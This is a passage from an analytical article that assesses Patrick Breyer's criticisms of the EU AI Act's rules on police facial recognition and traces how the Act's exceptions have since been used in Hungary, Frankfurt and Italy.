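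The Act also forbids police to use retrospective recognition "in an untargeted way", without any link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or the search for a specific missing person. It is unclear whether such a link is enough on its own. After a riot, police could argue that the link to the rioting allows them to identify everyone in the footage. The lawmakers' own explanation suggests otherwise. According to DATUREX's *Recital 95*, which reproduces that explanation, each search should be targeted by person, place and time, and use a closed set of lawfully acquired footage.

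The same cameras can be used for live and retrospective recognition, so much depends on where one ends and the other begins. Recognition is retrospective if it happens after a significant delay, which the European Commission considers to have passed at least once the person has probably left the place. The police may not scan a square live for a burglar, since burglary is not a listed offence, but they could run the same software on the square's recordings that evening.

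None of the safeguards for recordings applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The duties for high-risk systems in biometrics and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Until then, police searching recordings have to comply only with data protection law and national law. The delay also affects live recognition, because the rule that two trained people must confirm each match is one of the high-risk duties.

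### Could 6,000 warrants justify permanent scanning?

Breyer's most serious charge is that the rules on live recognition would allow any public space in Europe to be put under permanent surveillance, because, he says, over 6,000 people are wanted under European arrest warrants for the offences on the Act's list. He made the claim in the January release and repeated it in his release *Pirates don't support flawed AI Act*, issued on the day Parliament's lead committees approved the deal. Neither release gives a source for the figure.

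The 6,000 figure matters less than Breyer suggests. Police can search for a suspect without a European arrest warrant, so the pool of possible targets may be larger. But being wanted does not by itself justify a search in any particular place. The Act allows live recognition only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual", and police need evidence to support the time and area they request.

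One of the European Commission's examples is almost exactly Breyer's scenario. Police at a city festival compare everyone who enters with a watchlist of people wanted for drug trafficking and sexual offences. The Commission considers this illegal because the police are scanning in the hope of finding wanted criminals. They could scan for one named drug trafficker if they had reason to believe he would be there. The Commission also rules out scanning a football stadium crowd against a broad watchlist, and any indefinite use. It says the area scanned should not normally cover a whole city. On this reading, most of the London deployments described earlier would probably be illegal in the EU.

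Some rough arithmetic also counts against "permanent" and "any public space". Spread evenly over 27 countries, 6,000 people is about 220 per country. If each of them justified a week of scanning at one location every year, the average country would have about four locations under surveillance at any time. Many innocent people would be scanned, but this is far from permanent surveillance of every public space.

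Breyer's claim is therefore overstated, but the Act's limits are fairly loose. It sets no maximum duration or area, and police can ask for extensions. When police are responding to a terrorist threat, they may not need to know whom they are looking for or where an attack will happen. If a Christmas market were attacked, the Commission would allow scanning at the nearby station and at the destinations of trains that left shortly afterwards. The system relies on judges and officials being willing to refuse requests, and Breyer named Hungary as a government he did not trust with it.

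The negotiators' reply is in the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles. They argue, much as von der Leyen did in her 2021 answer to Breyer, that a strictly necessary use for a narrowly defined purpose outweighs the risks to people's rights. This argument answers the charge of permanent surveillance better than it answers his older objection that a search for one person scans everyone.

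Breyer also said that the Act "opens the door" to this surveillance. That is legally wrong, because Article 5 gives the police no power beyond what national law gives them. His phrase "instruction manual" is fairer. The Act specifies the purposes a government may permit, and the Commission's guidelines list what a national law might contain, from the form of the request to the accuracy of the software, though most of the items listed are safeguards.

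### Petty offences, homeless people and protesters

Breyer is right that police may search recordings over petty offences. The Act requires only "a criminal offence", whereas for live recognition it lists the offences that qualify. His example of graffiti sprayers holds wherever damaging property is a crime.

Breyer warned that cities could use the technology to remove homeless people for "trespassing", and said that this had happened in Como, Italy. The Act would allow a retrospective search only if trespassing is a crime in the country concerned, and only to investigate a specific case of it. A city could not use the technology just to keep track of people sleeping rough. But the text has no exception for the poor or for trivial cases, so the only remaining protection is the requirement that the search be strictly necessary.

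The European Commission largely confirms Breyer's reading on demonstrators. It describes a protest organiser who failed to notify the authorities, an offence with a maximum sentence of six months. The police identify him by comparing street camera footage with photographs on social media. The Commission says the AI Act does not prohibit this.

In a footnote, however, the Commission doubts that such a search would meet data protection law's requirement of strict necessity. The example is based on *Glukhin v Russia*, a 2023 case in which the European Court of Human Rights found the use of facial recognition against a peaceful protester disproportionate. Breyer's own example was police use of the technology after the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, where there was serious violence, so the *Glukhin* judgment would not necessarily protect people there. He is right about the AI Act, but his release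 leaves out the other laws that a protester could rely on.

### Behaviour, race and lie detectors

In the release on the committee vote, Breyer listed three more technologies that the Act leaves open to governments. He is right about behavioural surveillance, and the Act's protection against it is weaker than he described. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of examples for users of the Act, lists software that detects running, raised arms or a fighting stance. The page places such software outside even the high-risk category for law enforcement if it does not identify anyone. If a system also identifies people or reads their emotions, the high-risk rules for biometrics can apply. The negotiators can fairly reply that they did not trade away a ban on behavioural surveillance, because Parliament had narrowly rejected one in June 2023.

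Breyer's claim about "racial classification" is partly right. The Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. But the ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired images, or "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read on its own, that last phrase could exempt the police from the ban altogether.

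The European Commission reads the exception more narrowly, as covering only work on existing datasets, such as filtering images of child abuse to identify victims. It also says that sorting people by skin colour differs from inferring race and is not banned. An officer therefore could not use the software to search the footage for every black man, but might be able to search for every man with dark skin.

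Breyer is right about video lie detectors, the subject of his lawsuit over iBorderCtrl. The Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education. According to the European Commission, software that judges from tiny facial movements whether a suspect is telling the truth counts as high-risk, so police may use it if they meet the duties for high-risk systems and other laws allow it. The Commission stresses in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) that a high-risk classification does not make a system lawful under data protection or national law.

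Several respondents to a 2025 consultation asked the European Commission to ban emotion recognition in sensitive areas such as migration. The Commission replied in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) that it saw no immediate need, because it lacked evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient. Those rules had not yet taken effect, so such evidence could hardly have existed. The new bans that the European Parliament and Council added that July targeted AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material. The AI Act would still not prohibit a government from reviving iBorderCtrl.

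## The vote against the Act, and how its exceptions have been used since

### Two votes in early 2024

Parliament's lead committees approved the negotiated text on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. In the full chamber on 13 March, 523 members voted for the AI Act, 46 voted against and 49 abstained. Members voted once on the whole agreement, so they could not support the new bans and reject the rules on cameras.

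| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 153 | 1 | 4 |
| Social Democrats | 129 | 0 | 1 |
| Renew Europe | 80 | 2 | 7 |
| Greens/EFA | 58 | 6 | 0 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 38 | 8 | 13 |
| Identity and Democracy | 41 | 1 | 11 |
| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 |
| Members without a group | 20 | 7 | 9 |

The Act won 24 more votes than Parliament's own version had in June 2023, so losing the ban on real-time recognition did not reduce its support. The EPP, which had opposed the ban, and the Social Democrats, who had defended it, both supported the Act almost unanimously.

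The European Parliament's roll call shows that Breyer voted against the Act, as did the Czech Pirates Marcel Kolaja, Mikuláš Peksa and Markéta Gregorová. The only other Greens/EFA members to vote against it were Benoît Biteau and Damien Carême, both French. Several of Breyer's closest allies voted in favour, including Saskia Bricmont, who had commissioned the 2021 study of surveillance systems, and Alexandra Geese, who had drafted one of that year's letters to the Commission.

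Members of The Left cast almost half the votes against the Act. Not all of those votes were about biometric surveillance, since three of these members had also opposed the May 2023 text, which contained the ban. The abstentions of six German members of Renew are slightly stronger evidence of concern about surveillance, because one of the six was Svenja Hahn, who had protested in January when the limit on retrospective recognition was removed.

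### Breyer against his own group

In *Pirates*, his March press release for the plenary vote, Patrick Breyer said that Parliament had set out to ban biometric mass surveillance and was "ending up legitimising it". He agreed that AI needed regulation but would not accept what he saw as a surveillance state in exchange. A month earlier, in his release on the committee vote, he had also accused the EU of wanting to compete with China in "high-tech repression". The March release left out that comparison and his claim about 6,000 arrest warrants.

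Kolaja was more torn. He had negotiated rules for e-proctoring, software that watches students during online exams and can wrongly flag noise in a dormitory corridor as cheating. The Act classes this software as high-risk. He also welcomed the ban on social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behaviour. But he said national governments had inserted what amounted to a legal framework for tracking who had been where, when and with whom, and that this outweighed the rest.

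Most of their group supported the Act. Sergey Lagodinsky, who had negotiated for Greens/EFA in the civil liberties committee, conceded that the protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust". But he pointed to the bans on emotion recognition at work and in education, some predictive policing and some sorting of people by their traits. He also cited the fundamental rights assessments that some users of AI must now carry out, the environmental obligations and the high-risk status of AI used in migration. His colleague Kim van Sparrentak recalled the Dutch child benefits scandal and said that people would never again stand empty-handed against a computer. She also valued the new testing and transparency duties for the largest AI models.

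Lagodinsky's claim that the group had "substantially" improved the Commission's proposal on facial recognition is generous, since the main gain was a requirement to get permission before some searches of recordings. His wider case is stronger, because if Parliament had rejected the Act, there would have been no EU-wide ban on live recognition, even one with exceptions. Data protection law and national constitutions would still have limited governments, but those limits apply with the Act in place too.

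Breyer therefore needed a political argument for voting no, and he relied on the "instruction manual" argument. His vote also carried little risk, since the majority was never in doubt and six Greens could not have blocked the Act's other protections.

### The campaigners' verdict

Breyer's allies outside Parliament agreed with most of his criticism. The day after the December deal, Sarah Chander said in EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) that it was mostly "a shell of the AI law Europe really needs". Ella Jakubowska called the package on biometric surveillance "at best lukewarm" and said the EU had taken steps to legalise live facial recognition. EDRi also acknowledged that the conditions for live recognition were narrower than governments had wanted, a point Breyer's releases do not mention.

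The coalition's criticism became harsher after the limit on retrospective recognition was removed. Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* said that the Spanish officials leading the talks for the governments had promised no substantive changes after 8 December. France had reportedly pushed hardest for wider powers, with the Paris Olympics approaching. The coalition predicted that the Act would give governments "carte blanche". Like Breyer's phrase "opens the door", this overstated the Act's legal effect.

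Neither EDRi nor Reclaim Your Face called on members to reject the Act in these statements, but much of the movement shared Breyer's substantive objections. Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and ARTICLE 19, a free expression organisation, also criticised the failure to ban the technology outright.

### A ban in force, safeguards postponed

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus left the ban on live recognition in force. It postponed the limits on retrospective recognition to December 2027 because they are in Article 26, which sets out the duties of users of high-risk systems.

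The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as the EU was being drawn into a dispute over Italian surveillance. In *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia*, Padella (2026) calls this a paradox, because the EU had already weakened the law that Italy was accused of interpreting too loosely. His criticism is fair for recordings, which EU law will barely regulate for another year.

### Hungary and Frankfurt

Hungary, the country Breyer had singled out, outlawed events such as Budapest Pride on 18 March 2025, six weeks after the AI Act's prohibitions took effect. Parliament based the ban on the country's rules against showing homosexuality to minors. It also allowed police to identify participants by facial recognition and made taking part a petty offence, with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about 500 euros).

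Whether the AI Act forbids Hungarian police from using facial recognition on people at a prohibited march depends largely on how quickly they do it. Identifying marchers live would break the Act's ban on real-time recognition, because attending a prohibited march is not one of the offences listed as exceptions. If police photograph the crowd and compare the faces with an official database well after the event, that counts as retrospective recognition, and the Act's limits on it do not yet apply. Once they do, Hungary's practice may breach them, because the limits refer to criminal offences and Hungarian law treats petty offences, such as attending a prohibited march, as a separate category.

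The march went ahead on 28 June 2025 with more than 100,000 people, and police later announced that they would not pursue participants. The turnout is some evidence against Breyer's argument that surveillance keeps people from protesting, although many may have come because the government had banned the march. He was right about the Hungarian government's intentions. But Hungary did not need an exception in the Act, because it extended facial recognition powers that its police already had, and the Act has so far not stopped the practice.

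In Germany, the states write most police law. Hesse changed its law in December 2024, and in July 2025 police in Frankfurt began live facial recognition around the main railway station. Four years earlier, the parties forming Germany's federal government had promised to rule out biometric recognition in public. With a court's permission, the Frankfurt police may search for missing people, for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for people who pose a terrorist threat. These purposes closely resemble the Act's first two exceptions, which gave Hesse a ready-made list. The Act also prevents the state from using live facial recognition to look for shoplifters.

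### Italy writes the exceptions into law

Italian police wanted live facial recognition before the AI Act existed. In 2021 the country's data protection authority found that the interior ministry had no adequate legal basis for its planned system. According to Statewatch's *Italy*, the authority warned of a shift from surveilling particular people to "universal surveillance". The ministry later tested facial recognition at Rome's Olympic Stadium. IrpiMedia reports that, about a year before the government approved its 2026 decree, the authority demanded a suspension and the ministry complied the next day.

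On 24 June 2026 the Italian government sent parliament a draft decree to regulate such systems, which appears with the government's explanation in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). The explanation refers to the AI Act clause by clause. The draft adopts all three of the Act's exceptions for live recognition, and for suspects it uses the Act's list of offences instead of a shorter one.

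| Use in the June draft | Who gives permission | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Live, to prevent a serious threat or find a missing person or victim | Public prosecutor | Police start at once and ask within 24 hours; the prosecutor has another 24 to decide |
| Live, to find a suspect or fugitive in a criminal case | Judge for preliminary investigations | Police start at once and have 12 hours to inform the prosecutor, who has 24 to ask the judge, who has 48 to decide |
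| Retrospective, to identify a suspect after an offence | Nobody outside the police; a designated officer is responsible | No separate procedure |

Under the Italian draft, permission for live recognition would last up to 15 days and could be extended. The AI Act has no such maximum, so the draft was stricter on this point. But it set no limit on the number of extensions, so police could in principle keep scanning the same station for months with a prosecutor's cooperation.

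The emergency rules for criminal cases may be too slow for EU law. If the time limits run one after another, the request could reach the judge 36 hours after scanning began, whereas the Act allows 24.

The prosecutor's role is a bigger difficulty. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) notes that in other parts of criminal procedure a judge usually grants such permission, because the prosecutor represents one side. The Commission's guidelines also rule out permission from a prosecutor who supervises the police work in question. Italy can reply that its prosecutors belong to the judiciary, and that a search for a missing child may not involve a prosecution. That argument is reasonable, but it would be weaker if the same office later used the results in a criminal case.

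The draft allowed facial recognition on recordings only after an offence, and only to identify people already suspected on the basis of other evidence. This resembles the Act's exemption for the "initial identification" of a suspect, which may explain why the draft required no outside permission.

### Seven days of everyone's faces

The main dispute was over a paragraph in Article 10 of the draft. A system could process the biometric data of everyone who entered a place or event with particular public order needs, and store it for seven days. The police would also hold people's names and, in a stadium, their seat numbers. If someone committed a crime, police could compare the suspect's face with the database. Event organisers could pay for the equipment and lend it to the police free of charge.

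Breyer's central objection is that a search for one person puts everyone through a biometric check. It applies especially strongly here because the system would have processed the faces of an entire crowd before there was anyone to search for.

The government answered that collecting data and recognising people were separate stages. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) reports that this answer did not satisfy the data protection authority, which wanted the text to state that police could analyse the data only after a crime. The authority also thought the definition of the places covered was too broad.

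Filiberto Brozzetti, a researcher in the philosophy of law at Luiss University in Rome, defended the plan in *There are no concerns for democracy regarding AI-powered facial recognition* (Il Foglio, 2026). He argued that mere images are not biometric data and that the storage period was reasonable. The first point fits the June draft poorly, because the government's explanation mentions automated processing of biometric data on entry. By contrast, *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a submission to the Italian parliament, proposed deleting the whole article. It also proposed excluding drug trafficking from live recognition.

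On 30 July a Commission spokesperson said that the EU did not want AI to monitor people's daily movements in public. Newspapers treated this as a warning to Italy, but it was a mild one, because the spokesperson added, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*, that the Commission did not have all the facts to judge the Italian case in advance. The remark also concerned live recognition, while the disputed paragraph dealt with data stored for later. The Act's ban on building face databases by untargeted collection from the internet or CCTV seems more relevant, though it is debatable whether the ban covers people filmed at a stadium gate.

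The remark came at a bad moment for the government. That day, a committee in the lower house postponed its vote after an objection from Forza Italia, one of the governing parties. Other committees approved the draft but suggested that it distinguish more clearly between recording images and analysing them. The cabinet adopted a revised decree on 4 August. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) links the changes to the EU's intervention.

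Vinciguerra (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, reports that police may still keep images from squares, stadiums and demonstrations for seven days, but may not process them biometrically before an offence has occurred. After an offence, they may use facial recognition only to confirm the identity of someone already under suspicion. This is a real concession, although the cameras will still record everyone.

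Vinciguerra also presents a double check by prosecutor and judge as the most significant change. That looks less new, because the June draft already gave preventive searches to prosecutors and criminal investigations to judges. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, described the arrangement to the press but did not explain how it would differ from that draft.

### What the Act changed in Italy

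The decree became law as Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 and took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The next day, McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, described this as a deployment, though it is more certain that police now have the legal power to use the technology than that they have begun using it. They still need permission for each live use, and the June draft left the minimum accuracy standards to a later ministerial decree.

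Italy is the best evidence so far for Breyer's "instruction manual" argument. In 2021 a ministry there lacked a legal basis for live recognition. It obtained one five years later, and the Act made this easier because the government built the legal basis from the Act's exceptions. But the ministry already wanted live recognition before the Act, and without the Act Italy could have tried to pass a broader law. The Act also gave the decree's opponents a clear rule to cite, which probably helped them get the advance processing of everyone's faces removed.

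Breyer left Parliament in July 2024, before the prohibitions took effect, and has since campaigned mainly against "chat control", the EU's plan to have private messages scanned for child abuse material. In July 2026 Brando Benifei, who had negotiated the compromise Breyer voted against, said that the Italian draft risked the mass collection of biometric data and announced an urgent question to the Commission about how it would respond.
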